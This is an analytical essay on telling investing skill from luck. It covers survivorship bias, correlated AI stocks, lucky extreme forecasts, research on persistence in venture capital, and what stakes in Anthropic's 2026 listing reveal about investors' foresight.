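Some mutual fund managers probably have lasting skill. *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* reports large differences in skill between managers that persist for as long as ten years. These differences appear mostly in the size of the funds, because investors recognise better managers and give them more money. Beating the market is harder with a bigger fund, since its own trades move prices, so a skilled manager's clients may earn only ordinary returns. Ordinary returns are therefore weak evidence that a manager lacks skill.

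### The funds that disappear from the data

Hedge funds are harder to study because they choose whether to report their returns to databases. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a group by the members that lasted. Suppose hedge funds have no skill, so their excess returns average zero, with a standard deviation of 20% a year. Suppose also that any fund that trails its benchmark by more than 20% in its first year closes and drops out of the database. About 16% of the funds close, and the rest have an average excess return of nearly 6% for that year.

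Backfill bias arises when funds join a database late and add their past returns. A firm can start four small funds with its own money, run them for a year, and then report only the best one. If none of the four has any skill and their volatility is again 20%, the best will beat its benchmark by about 21 percentage points on average. William Fung and David Hsieh estimated in 2000 that survivorship inflated average hedge fund returns by about three percentage points a year, and that backfill added about 1.4 points.

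Survival isn't always a sign of skill. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), the average skill of those who survive selection can rise at first and then fall, even though skill is unrelated to how much risk people take.

Public attention to AI investors creates the same survivorship bias as a database does. If a fund had borrowed heavily and collapsed when DeepSeek's model sent AI shares down in January 2025, few people in 2026 would remember its manager's views on superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's record is more complete than most because his fund was already famous when it lost 65% in a quarter.

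### Twenty shares can be one bet

Counting an investor's winning AI shares can overstate the evidence of skill, because AI shares rise and fall together. If each rise were an independent coin flip, the odds against 20 picks all rising would be about a million to one. Because the shares move together, 20 rises are much more likely than that.

Suppose an investor holds equal amounts of n shares with the same volatility, and every pair of them has a correlation of ρ. The variance of the whole portfolio is then the same as that of N independent shares, where

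N = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 20 shares and a correlation of 0.6, N is 20 ÷ 12.4, or about 1.6. Adding more shares barely raises N, because it can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is about 1.7 here. With a correlation of 0.1, the 20 shares would be equivalent to about seven independent ones.

Portfolio managers use a rule that an investor's information ratio is roughly the correlation between their forecasts and what happens, multiplied by the square root of the number of independent bets they make per year. Someone whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.1 with the results needs 100 independent bets a year to reach an information ratio of 1, and then four years to reach a t-statistic of 2. With 1.6 bets a year, reaching that t-statistic would take about 250 years, or ten years even if the correlation were 0.5.

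An investor can do better than this by betting on differences between AI companies. The correlation of 0.6 comes largely from news that moves the whole sector, so the shares' returns are much less correlated once we subtract the return of an AI basket. If someone buys one chipmaker and shorts another, a general boom isn't enough to make the bet profitable. Changing positions also adds bets. Buying more when AI shares fell in January 2025 was a separate decision from buying them in 2024, so it counts as extra evidence, but holding the same shares through both years doesn't.

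### Why a correct extreme prediction can be a bad sign

Luck can make a bad forecaster look as good as a skilled one, or even better than one, as Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010). They used a formal model to show that someone who correctly predicts a rare event may be a worse forecaster than people who missed it. They also compared this result with two laboratory experiments and with real economic forecasts.

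Suppose, for example, that inflation averages 2% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each forecaster has very noisy evidence about next year's inflation, with a typical error of about 1.7 points. The best forecast is then a quarter of the way from the average to the figure the evidence points to. If the evidence points to 4%, a careful forecaster says 2.5%, while another overreacts and says 4%.

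Inflation goes above 4% about 2.3% of the time. The overreacting forecaster predicts this 16% of the time, and about one in 12 of these predictions comes true, so he makes a correct extreme call roughly once every 75 forecasts. The careful forecaster makes one only about once every 57,000 forecasts, but has a typical error of 0.9 points, compared with the overreactor's 1.7. Someone who knew nothing and always predicted 2% would have a typical error of 1.0 points, which is still smaller than the overreactor's.

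Suppose that only one forecaster in 100 overreacts, and that everyone makes 100 forecasts. About 80% of the people who correctly predict inflation above 4% at least once will be overreactors. Someone who looks for experts by asking who predicted the last surge will mostly find the worst forecasters.

In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview with the Harvard Business Review, Denrell (2013) said that people whose wild predictions came true in laboratory experiments were on average the worst predictors, though others remembered them for their successes. He thought personality explained who made wild predictions in the experiments. Outside the laboratory, people also have reasons to be bold, such as television ratings.

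For the field test, Denrell and Fang used three years of quarterly interest rate and inflation forecasts that the Wall Street Journal had collected from economists. They counted a result as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast, and measured how often each economist's forecast for those results was also that far from the average. The correlation between this measure and the economist's average error was 0.53, so the economists who predicted extreme results most often tended to be less accurate overall. The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, was the least accurate overall, with an average error of 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for the others.

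Denrell's example of a lucky hit is Sung Won Sohn, whose forecast was the closest in the last period of the data after he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two. Sohn was one of the few to predict high inflation. He overreacted to weak evidence, crediting his forecast to a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans.

### When the result fails

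The argument depends on why forecasters make extreme predictions. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* reports Fang's explanation that they overreact to signals. But a forecaster could also make extreme predictions because he has better evidence than other people.

In the same inflation example, an expert whose evidence has a typical error of only half a point should move his forecast 80% of the way towards that evidence. He predicts inflation above 4% about once in 80 forecasts, and about seven in ten of those predictions are right, so he makes a correct extreme call roughly once every 110 forecasts. That is almost as often as the overreactor, so one correct call does very little to show which of them made it. False alarms separate them better, because in 100 forecasts the overreactor will have about 15 and the expert will probably have none.

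People tend to forget false alarms. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that the public often judges forecasters only after an extreme event, and that under this rule "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites two studies by specialists that made the same mistake, grading weather forecasts only when an extreme event occurred, and warns that this rewards models for predicting extremes too often.

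An early believer in rapid AI progress might be an expert or someone who overreacts to evidence. Someone who worked at OpenAI in 2023 had better evidence about AI than most investors did, which favours expertise. But in experiments, people generally overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In surveys from 89 countries, forecasters overreact when predicting growth, inflation and similar measures two or more years ahead, which is about as far as the AI investors were looking. Looking for false alarms can distinguish the two, as Dubach did by checking the failed predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay as well as the successful ones.

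### Objections to Denrell and Fang

A contributor to the trading blog Daily Speculations complained that the study covered only mid-2002 to mid-2005, data already old when the Harvard Business Review interview came out in 2013, and suspected that the researchers had left out less convenient years. He had worked on forecasting studies himself but had never seen the 20% measure. He also thought the 0.53 correlation was to be expected by chance, since people who stray far from the average will naturally have large errors.

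The last complaint is only partly right. When an economist strays from the average and is correct, his error on that forecast is small, which should lower the correlation. The correlation is positive because the same economists also strayed on other occasions and were wrong. Denrell and Fang set out to explain this behaviour, so it can't count against them, though it does make their finding less surprising.

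The short period is a more serious problem. Three years contain only about a dozen quarters, and a surprise in inflation or interest rates affects every forecaster at once. Fifty-five economists who face the same few surprises aren't fifty-five independent tests, just as twenty AI shares that move on the same news aren't twenty independent bets. The data fit the theory, but they can't show how strong the effect is in general.

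Denrell said he used the Wall Street Journal survey because its forecasters had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. But earlier research on surveys of economists found that some forecasters seem to publish more extreme predictions than they believe. If so, part of the pattern comes from people seeking attention. An investor with his own money at stake has less reason to go beyond what he believes than a hedge fund manager, who typically takes a share of his clients' profits and doesn't have to repay their losses.

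Rudolf Hauser, another contributor to Daily Speculations, raised the problem of timing. Someone who predicted the 2008 financial collapse for good reasons, but too early, would have looked wrong for several quarters, and a client who followed him might have lagged for years and still avoided the collapse. Hauser thought such a person might be worth listening to in future, but added that being right once for the right reasons doesn't guarantee ever being right again. This is a fair limit on the study, because we can't learn much from quarterly inflation forecasts about people who make one big prediction over a decade.

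A forecaster can also make money without being accurate. The overreactor in the inflation example forecasts worse than someone who always predicts the average, but when he predicts inflation above 4%, it happens 8.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% in general. If the market price didn't reflect his evidence, a contract on that event would sell for 2.3 cents on the dollar, and buying it would return about 3.7 times his money on average. His evidence is real, but he exaggerates how much it proves. He can get rich by making many small bets, but he will go broke if he stakes as much as his beliefs justify, as an overconfident bettor does in Kelly's system.

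Denrell agreed with a Harvard Business Review interviewer that one hit in the stock market can bring huge gains, but said that people who then rely on whoever had the hit probably won't come out ahead. He also said that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all", and that even two are probably a fluke. The paper makes the weaker claim that such predictions may indicate poor ability. This is easier to defend, because two correct calls from someone with no false alarms would be good evidence of expertise.

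### Why the top performers may not be the best

Recklessness can produce the same pattern in returns as skill. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model by James March in which many firms compete and each firm's performance varies at random around its own average. The more firms compete, the more likely the winner is to be the one with the most variable performance, whatever its average.

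Suppose 1,000 cautious funds beat the market by an average of 5% a year with a standard deviation of 10%, and 50 reckless funds trail it by an average of 5% with a standard deviation of 40%. In a given year, the best cautious fund will typically beat the market by about 37%. About seven of the reckless funds will do better than that, and the best of them will beat the market by about 85%. The top of the ranking will therefore be almost entirely funds that trail the market on average.

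Denrell and Chengwei Liu (2012) found that top performers can be worse than the runners-up even when nobody chooses to take more risk. In their model, early success makes later success more likely, as when a popular song gets more airtime, and this effect is stronger for some people than for others. A very extreme result suggests that the effect was strong, so it is weaker evidence of merit, and the people with the highest expected merit come just below the top.

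Liu and Tsay report a similar pattern among 8,297 acts on the Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 typically peaked between 40th and 45th with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th were predicted to do best with their next single. Liu and Tsay cite "Gangnam Style", the 2012 music video by the Korean performer PSY, as an example of a hit that depended on exceptional luck.

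The chart data cover songs, so they don't show that this happens with investors, and nobody knows whether the best funds lose their edge in the same way. But early success helps an investor too, because it brings in clients and makes founders want the investor's money.

A second success may add little evidence of ability if the first brought resources that help anyone succeed again. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) gives an example in which half of the people have high ability. The high-ability people succeed in the first period 60% of the time, and the others succeed 40% of the time. After a success, the rates rise to 70% and 59.5%. Because these rates are so close, someone who succeeds twice has a 64% chance of having high ability, compared with 60% after a single success.

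Failure takes resources away. Suppose people with high ability still succeed half the time after a failure, while others succeed only 5% of the time. Then someone who fails and later succeeds has an 87% chance of having high ability, much higher than the chance for someone who succeeded twice. But if the others succeed 20% of the time after a failure, that chance is only about 63%, which is no longer higher than after two successes.

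Denrell and colleagues found signs of the effect in real data. Canadian hockey players who reached the National Hockey League without being picked for the junior league scored more points and earned higher salaries than those who had been picked. In an experiment with music downloads, among songs that ended with the same market share, those that started out unpopular were better than those that started out popular. To illustrate the problem, they describe two venture capital managers whose funds are worth the same after six years. One had an early hit that attracted good start-ups to her fund, and the other had three bad years before she did well. Which manager a firm should hire depends on how much an early hit improves a venture capitalist's later investments.

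## Do venture capitalists who succeed once succeed again, and why?

A second success is strong evidence of skill only if the first one didn't help cause it. Venture capital is the best place to test this, because firms raise one fund after another and good results repeat far more than among mutual funds or hedge funds. Most economists agree that venture capital has this tendency, called persistence, but they disagree about how much of it an outsider could have used and whether it comes from judgement.

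### Comparing one fund with the next

A venture firm invests a fund's money over about five years and returns the proceeds to its clients within ten to twelve years. It usually starts raising another fund once it has invested much of the current one. A firm that lasts therefore raises a series of funds, and researchers can check whether good funds tend to come from the same firms.

Researchers testing whether success repeats need a measure that doesn't credit a fund for a rising stock market. Kaplan and Schoar (2005), in *Private Equity Performance*, used the public market equivalent (PME), which is a fund's result divided by what the same cash flows would have earned in a share index. In one of their examples, a fund invests $50 million in March 1997 and returns $100 million in March 2000, a gain of 26% a year. The same money would have grown to $103.5 million in the S&P 500, so the fund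 has a PME of 0.97 and did slightly worse than the index. Another fund invests $50 million in March 2000 and returns $50 million three years later. That money would have shrunk to $29.5 million in the index, so this fund has a PME of 1.69 despite making no profit.

Kaplan and Schoar found that firms that beat their industry with one fund tended to beat it with the next and the one after that. But their data came from voluntary reports, and about half of the funds in the database gave no performance figures. Later researchers also showed that the database had flaws.

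In *Has persistence persisted in private equity?*, Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with better records. Their data came from the accounting systems of institutions that invest in the funds, so a manager couldn't hide a bad fund by ceasing to report on it. The sample has 1,408 American venture funds started between 1984 and 2015, and includes the firm's previous fund for 765 of them. Harris and colleagues ranked each fund by PME against the others started in the same year and divided the ranking into quarters.

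When a venture capital firm had a top-quartile fund, its next fund was also in the top quartile 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from luck alone. After a bottom-quartile fund, the next fund was in the top quartile only 10% of the time. The next fund's public market equivalent (PME) averaged 2.22 after a top-quartile fund and 0.75 after a bottom-quartile fund.

Venture firms can have a high repeat rate without skill if some of them always take bigger risks. Korteweg and Sorensen showed this with coins in a 2014 draft of a paper on skill and luck. Half of the firms in their example flip a coin that returns plus or minus 10%, and the other half flip one that returns plus or minus 25%. The top quartile then consists of the funds that earned 25%. Half of those firms' next funds will be in the top quartile again and the other half will be in the bottom quartile, although no firm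 is better than any other on average. Among the real venture funds that followed a top-quartile fund, only 12% landed in the bottom quartile, so risk-taking can't be the whole explanation.

### What an investor could have known

Clients have to decide whether to invest in a venture firm's next fund before anyone knows the current fund's final PME. A firm typically raises its next fund three to five years into the life of the current one, or even earlier, when the current fund's gains are mostly unrealised. Harris and colleagues therefore ranked the previous funds again, using only the results that clients could have seen shortly before the next fund began to invest.

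The gap between good and bad firms shrank. The table shows the average PME of the next fund, depending on how the firm's previous fund ranked:

| Previous fund | Judged by its latest results | Judged when the next fund was raised | Judged when the next fund was raised, funds after 2000 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quartile | 2.22 | 1.81 | 1.37 |
| Second quartile | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| Third quartile | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.19 |
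| Bottom quartile | 0.75 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| None (first-time fund) | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.45 |

The repeat rate also fell. If a client after 2000 had backed only firms whose current fund was in the top quartile, 51 of the 168 new funds (30%) would have finished in the top quartile. Luck would have produced about 42.

The gap shrinks partly because rankings change while funds are still running. Buyout funds buy whole established companies. Of those in the top quartile when their firm raised its next fund, only 54% finished there, and the pattern was similar for venture funds. Firms also choose when to raise a new fund, and only 11% of the next venture funds came from firms whose current fund was in the bottom quartile at the time.

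First-time funds did slightly better after 2000 than funds from firms with a top-quartile record, though the difference is small enough to be chance. A good record did help clients avoid bad funds, since 18.5% of the funds from those firms ended in the bottom quartile, compared with 31% of first-time funds. Harris and colleagues suggest that experienced people who have left established firms may run some of the first-time funds, and those managers would already have a record.

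Anyone judging an AI venture fund in 2026 has only this weaker evidence. At the end of 2020, between 73% and 87% of the value of venture funds started between 2013 and 2015 was still on paper. A fund that began buying AI start-ups in 2022 is even younger than those funds were at the time.

### Why good firms are hard to identify

Korteweg and Sørensen (2017), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, tried to separate lasting differences between firms from luck. They studied 1,924 private funds that firms had raised between 1969 and 2001 and later wound up, including 842 venture funds. In their model, a fund's total return over ten years is the sum of four parts:

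fund's return = average for its type + ten years of the firm's lasting edge + shocks shared with the firm's overlapping funds + the fund's own luck

Lasting advantages account for an estimated 3.5% of the variance in venture funds' returns, shared shocks for about 10%, and luck for about 87%.

A venture firm at the 75th percentile of true ability can still expect to earn 6.6 percentage points a year more than one at the 25th percentile, which is a large difference. But a fund's annual return typically differs by about 26 points from what its firm's ability would predict, about five times as much as expected returns typically vary between firms.

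A venture firm whose first five funds put it in the top quartile has only a 37% chance of truly belonging there, compared with 25% for a firm picked at random. After 50 funds, far more than any firm in the data had managed, the chance would still be 53%. Korteweg and Sorensen estimated in the 2014 draft of their paper that a client would need to see 25 to 50 funds to identify a top venture firm with reasonable certainty, and in the published version they put it at 25 or more. A firm that raised a fund every three years would take 75 years to raise 25.

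These numbers seem to contradict the repeat rates that Harris and colleagues found, but showing that firms differ is much easier than showing which ones are better. Korteweg and Sørensen illustrate this with 60 firms that each make two investments, where half of all the investments succeed. If the firms were equally good, we would expect 15 to succeed twice, 30 to succeed once and 15 to fail twice. Suppose we instead find 20 in each group. More firms than expected have succeeded twice or failed twice, which could be chance with only 60 firms, but with millions it would mean that some firms are better than others.

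We still can't tell which firms are good, because some that succeed twice are mediocre and got lucky. If firms' true chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a firm that has succeeded twice has a 75% chance of succeeding a third time, but also a 30% chance of not being among the best third of firms.

Harris and colleagues averaged the results of 237 funds that followed a top-quartile fund, which cancelled out much of the luck. Someone judging a single firm can't average over that many funds.

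Part of the persistence between successive funds also comes from counting the same events twice. A firm's successive venture funds overlap by about six years on average, so they are exposed to the same booms and may hold the same companies. Korteweg and Sørensen attribute 44% of the link between successive funds to this overlap, averaged across fund types. The problem could be severe in AI, where a firm whose 2021 and 2023 funds both backed the same successful laboratory would have two winning funds from a single decision.

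The overlap doesn't explain everything, though. Harris and colleagues also compared 494 venture funds with the same firm's fund two earlier, which is much less likely to hold the same companies. When that earlier fund's PME was 10% higher, the later fund did about 2.3% better, compared with about 3.5% when they used the immediately preceding fund.

Past returns are too noisy to tell clients enough on their own. Korteweg and Sørensen think this is why clients now ask firms about individual deals, internal culture and how partners share the profits.

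### Do venture portfolios beat random ones?

Researchers can also test an investor's ability to pick companies by comparing the investor's portfolio with random ones. In *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026), Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen did this for 8,249 investors and 26,522 start-ups founded between 2010 and 2022. They built 1,000 random versions of each portfolio by replacing every deal with one drawn at random from the same year, industry group and region.

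The real portfolios looked almost the same as the random ones. Investors were no more likely than chance to have a portfolio in which the average company did extremely well, and even the highest-ranked investors did no better than the luckiest random portfolios. The only difference was that real investors were about two percentage points less likely to have a portfolio in which no company raised more money.

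The measure of success is crude, however. Knicker and colleagues didn't know what the start-ups were worth, so they divided the size of each company's next funding round by the size of its current one. They scored a company zero if it raised nothing more within three years, although a few such companies may have become profitable and stopped needing investors. They also weighted all of an investor's deals equally, so they couldn't see whether the investor had put the most money into the best companies.

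Knicker and colleagues warn against concluding that individual managers have no skill, and their test could easily miss a modest amount of it. If skill explained 3.5% of the variance in their data, as it does in Korteweg and Sørensen's estimates, removing it would narrow the spread of results by less than 2%.

Like a benchmark made of AI shares, the test also doesn't measure skill at choosing the right industry, because the random substitutes come from the same industry. The findings are therefore evidence against special skill at picking companies, but investors may still be able to tell early that a whole technology will succeed, which is the skill AI investors claim.

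*Predicting success in the worldwide start-up network*, a 2019 study, found that the busiest backers of very young companies, such as Y Combinator and Techstars, succeeded about as often as if they had chosen at random. Large firms that invest later succeeded more often, probably because older companies have growth figures that investors can check.

### What early success brings

*The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018; published in a journal in 2020) tests whether venture firms can keep choosing the right industries. It covers investments that American venture firms made between 1961 and 2008, with outcomes up to 2016. Its main measure of success is whether the company went public, which about 20% did.

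"The Persistent Effect of Initial Success" found that each additional company that went public among a venture firm's first ten investments predicted a rate of public listings about 1.6 percentage points higher among its later investments, or 8% of the average rate. For example, if roughly 20% of later companies go public for a firm with two early listings, we should expect roughly 21.6% for a firm with three. This link is much weaker than the correlation of nearly 0.7 that Kaplan and Schoar reported between successive venture funds, partly because a single company's outcome is noisier than a whole fund's.

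About half of the effect disappeared when Nanda and colleagues compared firms only with others that invested in the same industry, state, stage and year. The effect also faded with time and was gone by about the 60th company a firm invested in, which an average firm reaches in its third or fourth fund.

Nanda and colleagues next asked where the early successes came from. For each firm's first ten investments, they looked at start-ups from the same industry, state, stage and year that the firm had not backed. When the share of those start-ups that went public was 10 percentage points higher, the firm's own later investments were about 4% more likely to go public. One more listing among the firm's own first ten companies predicted an increase of almost exactly the same size. If early success had come from choosing or coaching particular companies, the fate of start-ups the firm hadn't backed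 shouldn't have predicted its later results. The researchers concluded that early success depended almost entirely on investing in the right place at the right time.

Starting in a good field could be a sign of foresight, so the researchers looked at firms' later moves into fields they hadn't tried in their first ten investments. Firms that had started in good fields were no better than other firms at choosing good new ones. This is the closest that research on venture capital comes to testing whether someone who foresaw one technology will foresee the next, and the result is discouraging. But it is an average over many firms, so a few could still have this ability.

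Early success did change the deals that firms made. Each early success made a firm about one percentage point more likely to invest alongside others and raised the number of co-investors by about 4%. Successful firms also became better connected to other investors and put a smaller share of their money into start-ups' first funding rounds, when prospects are hardest to judge. These changes accounted for 57% to 74% of the persistence that remained after the comparison within the same industry, state, stage and year.

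Nanda and colleagues think successful firms keep succeeding because they get better access to deals. A promising start-up often has several offers to choose from, and its existing investors can influence who joins the next round. Founders and existing investors both prefer a firm with a good reputation. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Hsu, who found that founders accept lower valuations from more prestigious firms. They also quote Chris Dixon, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, who said that success is probably "10% about picking, and 90% about sourcing the right deals".

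This would explain why persistence is common in venture capital and rare in public markets. Anyone can buy Nvidia shares at the market price, so an investor's reputation doesn't get him a better deal. Reputation does matter for stakes in private laboratories, because an investor famous for one AI success may get offers that other people never see. A second success would then add little evidence of ability, as in the example that Denrell and colleagues gave.

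Access may matter most in a boom, when more investors are competing for the best start-ups. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Shi and others, in which well-connected firms were more successful than other firms during booms but not during busts. If that holds for AI, an investor's record from the boom years may be a poor guide to later results.

The access explanation has weaknesses. Nanda and colleagues couldn't see which deals each firm could have joined, so they inferred access from how firms' behaviour changed. They also counted a modest listing the same as one that returned a hundred times the investment. They acknowledge that they can't detect skill at putting more money into winners and abandoning losers. That skill could matter a lot, since a few companies produce most of the profit in venture capital.

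### Evidence of real skill

Some studies give more credit to the investors. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2007 estimate by Morten Sørensen that roughly 60% of venture returns come from finding and choosing deals and 40% from helping companies after investing.

That 60% combines receiving good offers with choosing well among them, so foresight can account for only some of it. The other 40% covers things like strategic advice and help with recruiting staff and finding customers, which take skill but don't require investors to know where a technology is going.

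Sørensen used the number of investments a firm had made as a stand-in for its quality, and found that companies backed by more experienced firms succeeded more often. Nanda and colleagues found the same when they compared firms. But when they followed individual firms over time, success rates fell as the firms made more investments. The firms that started best declined most, and those that started worst improved most, which looks more like luck evening out than firms learning from experience.

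In a 2015 paper, Michael Ewens and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found large and lasting differences in performance between individual partners, and most of the persistence followed the person, not the firm. This is evidence that a famous firm's name doesn't explain all of the persistence, because partners at the same firm share the name. It is weaker evidence against the idea that persistence comes from access to better deals, because founders often want a particular partner on their board, and partners can take their relationships with them when they change firms.

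The best evidence that anyone can repeatedly choose the right industry and time comes from founders. Gompers, Kovner, Lerner and Scharfstein (2010) found that founders who had already built a successful company were more likely to succeed with their next one than first-time founders or founders who had failed. Unlike the venture firms that Nanda and colleagues studied, successful founders also tended to choose good industries and good years again. Reputation may help too, since suppliers and customers are more willing to commit themselves to someone who has succeeded before. But founders spend years working in the market they choose, and they may learn things about it that an investor with dozens of companies wouldn't.

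Venture capitalists could also be skilled as a group even if none of them was better than the rest. Studies of persistence compare firms, so they detect only differences in skill. If all firms were equally good at spotting strong start-ups, luck alone would determine their rankings, but their clients would still benefit from that skill.

Harris and colleagues found an average PME of 1.29 for venture funds, which means that the average fund left its clients with 29% more than the S&P 500 would have. This isn't clear proof that venture capitalists as a group are skilled, because venture investments are riskier than an index and PME doesn't adjust for the extra risk. The average also fell from above 4 for funds that began in 1996 to about 0.7 for those that began in 2000. The later funds invested at the peak of the internet bubble, which is a more plausible explanation for the drop than venture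 capitalists losing most of their ability in four years.

### How venture capitalists say they choose

Gompers and colleagues surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. The survey took place between November 2015 and March 2016, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, so the answers predate the current AI boom. Many respondents had graduated from three leading American business schools.

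The average firm considered 200 companies a year and invested in four. More than 30% of deals came through the investors' professional networks, another 20% from other investors, and 8% from companies they had already backed. The firms found almost 30% themselves, and only 10% came from founders who approached them. This fits the idea that connections determine which companies an investor can choose from.

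Investors thought that choosing deals mattered more than access to them. When Gompers and colleagues asked for the most important source of value, 49% named deal selection, 27% the help they gave companies after investing, and 23% deal flow. Firms with an above-average record of listings were less likely to name deal flow, at 19% compared with 31% for the others. The successful firms may choose better, but they may also take their regular access to the best deals for granted and credit themselves for choosing among them.

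Detailed forecasts play a small part in these choices. 47% of firms considered the founding team the most important factor, while 37% named something about the business, such as its product or market. One in five venture capitalists said they didn't forecast a company's cash flows, as did 31% of those who invest in very young companies. Few used discounted cash flow, the standard method for turning a forecast of future profits into a value today. The most common measure was how many times over they expected to get their money back, and 9% used no numerical measure.

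Investors who don't forecast the profits of a company that has no product yet may well be right not to, but this makes their returns harder to interpret. An expected multiple implies some forecast of what the company will be worth, but not a particular date for artificial general intelligence. An investor could acquire a large stake in a leading AI laboratory because he trusted its founders. His profit would then be evidence that he judges people well, but he might have no better idea than anyone else of what AI will do next.

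The investors' explanations of their past successes support the same conclusion. More than half said timing had been important, and more than half said luck had been. Gompers and colleagues take this as a sign that the answers were honest, because boastful investors would have played down luck and emphasised their own contribution, which almost nobody named as the main cause. Among investors who specialised in information technology, 55% said the team had mattered most, 16% said timing, and 7% said the technology.

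## What does a stake in one huge AI winner show?

Venture capitalists can do well without detailed forecasts because they need only a few enormous successes. Their returns follow a power law, meaning that a few investments produce most of the total gain. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) found in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* that about 55% of venture-backed American start-ups closed at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, and those produced about half of what investors got back.

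They also obtained the records of one successful venture firm, whose partners had scored each company when they first invested in it. The scores had a correlation of about 0.1 with the eventual results, so they explained roughly 1% of the variation. The partners could hardly tell in advance which of their companies would make the firm's reputation. They may still have been good at rejecting bad companies, which the records couldn't show because they covered only companies the firm had backed.

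### How one company makes a fund

Suppose a $300 million fund puts $10 million into each of 30 companies, with these results:

| Number of companies | Each one returns | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | $2 million | $34 million |
| 11 | $15 million | $165 million |
| 1 | $60 million | $60 million |
| 1 | $500 million | $500 million |

The clients get back $759 million before fees, about 2.5 times their money. If a share index doubled over the same period, the fund's PME is roughly 1.27, which is a good result. Two thirds of the proceeds came from one company. If the partners had judged the other 29 companies the same way but missed this one and backed another of the $2 million failures, they would have returned $261 million, lost 13% of their clients' money and had a PME of about 0.44.

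If one start-up in 100 becomes a winner on this scale, a firm that picks 30 companies at random has a 26% chance of holding at least one. A firm that is twice as good at finding winners has a 45% chance. If one firm in ten is that good, owning a winner raises the probability that a firm is in that group from 10% to 16%. Owning two or more raises it to 27%, but only if the first winner didn't help the firm get into the second.

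The size of the investment can show more. A firm that kept adding to its stake in the future winner while dropping other companies had probably noticed something about it, though partners may also invest more only because the company had early success.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at about $97, up 17%. Some analysts saw the debut as good news for AI investing in general. But Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford professor, said in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) that a 17% rise is about average for an American listing, so it mostly reflects how banks price new shares.

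Anthropic's growth before the listing is more informative. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). People who had bet on rapid growth in demand for its products were right, whatever happens to the shares.

PitchBook, a company that collects data on private investments, counts more than 400 venture investors in Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026) had put the number at roughly 300 in September, so the total depends on the source. Either way, owning shares in Anthropic is weak evidence that any one investor has foresight. Suppose 1,000 venture firms could have bought the shares and 100 of them have foresight. Even if all 100 bought, they would make up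 only a quarter of 400 holders, so owning Anthropic would raise the probability that a firm has foresight from 10% to at most 25%.

The holders differ much more in when they bought and what they paid. Here is roughly what some of them had made at the offering price:

| Holder | When it bought | Money in | Value at about $83 a share | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers of FTX's old stake | 2024 | $1.34 billion | $37 billion | 28 |
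| Amazon | 2023 to 2026 | $18 billion | $161 billion | 9 |
| Lightspeed | from March 2025 | over $3 billion | $25 billion | up to 8 |
| Google | up to the listing | $33 billion | $147 billion | 4.5 |
| Iconiq | from 2025 | over $6 billion | over $26 billion | about 4 |

Sound Ventures, co-founded by the actor Ashton Kutcher, invested $435 million and holds a stake worth about $7 billion, or 16 times its money. If these multiples measured understanding of AI, Google, which builds some of the world's best models, would rank well below Sound Ventures. Google's multiple is low partly because it bought another $10 billion of shares at the offering price. Without those shares, the multiple is about six.

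The late buyers had varied reasons for investing. Point Nine, which specialises in very young companies, invested in Anthropic when it was already worth $380 billion. Point Nine's *Why We Invested in Anthropic* explains that the opportunity arose because Anthropic had just acquired Vercept, a company Point Nine had backed. The firm may have had excellent reasons to accept, but it got the chance through an earlier deal it had made for other reasons.

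### FTX's early bet

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. In late 2021, he bought about 13.5% of Anthropic for $500 million. 虎嗅网's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026) describes Anthropic at the time as a laboratory of about 40 people that had not yet released Claude. FTX collapsed in November 2022. To repay customers, its bankruptcy administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.34 billion, or 2.7 times what Bankman-Fried had paid.

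The same shares would have been worth $43.3 billion at the close of the first day's trading, 32 times what the administrators received, according to Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026). Whether the return was 2.7 times or 87 times, Bankman-Fried had chosen the same company, and the difference came from a fraud, a run on his exchange and the administrators' legal duties.

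The administrators seem to have sold the shares at the going rate, although Grigera Naón says the buyers got them at fire-sale prices. 虎嗅网 puts the stake at 44.5 million shares, so the administrators got about $30 a share. Notice's *Anthropic Report* (2024), which takes its prices from corporate filings, lists the same $30 for one share class in Anthropic's next funding round after 2023. Almost everybody, including whoever set that price, underestimated what Anthropic would be worth.

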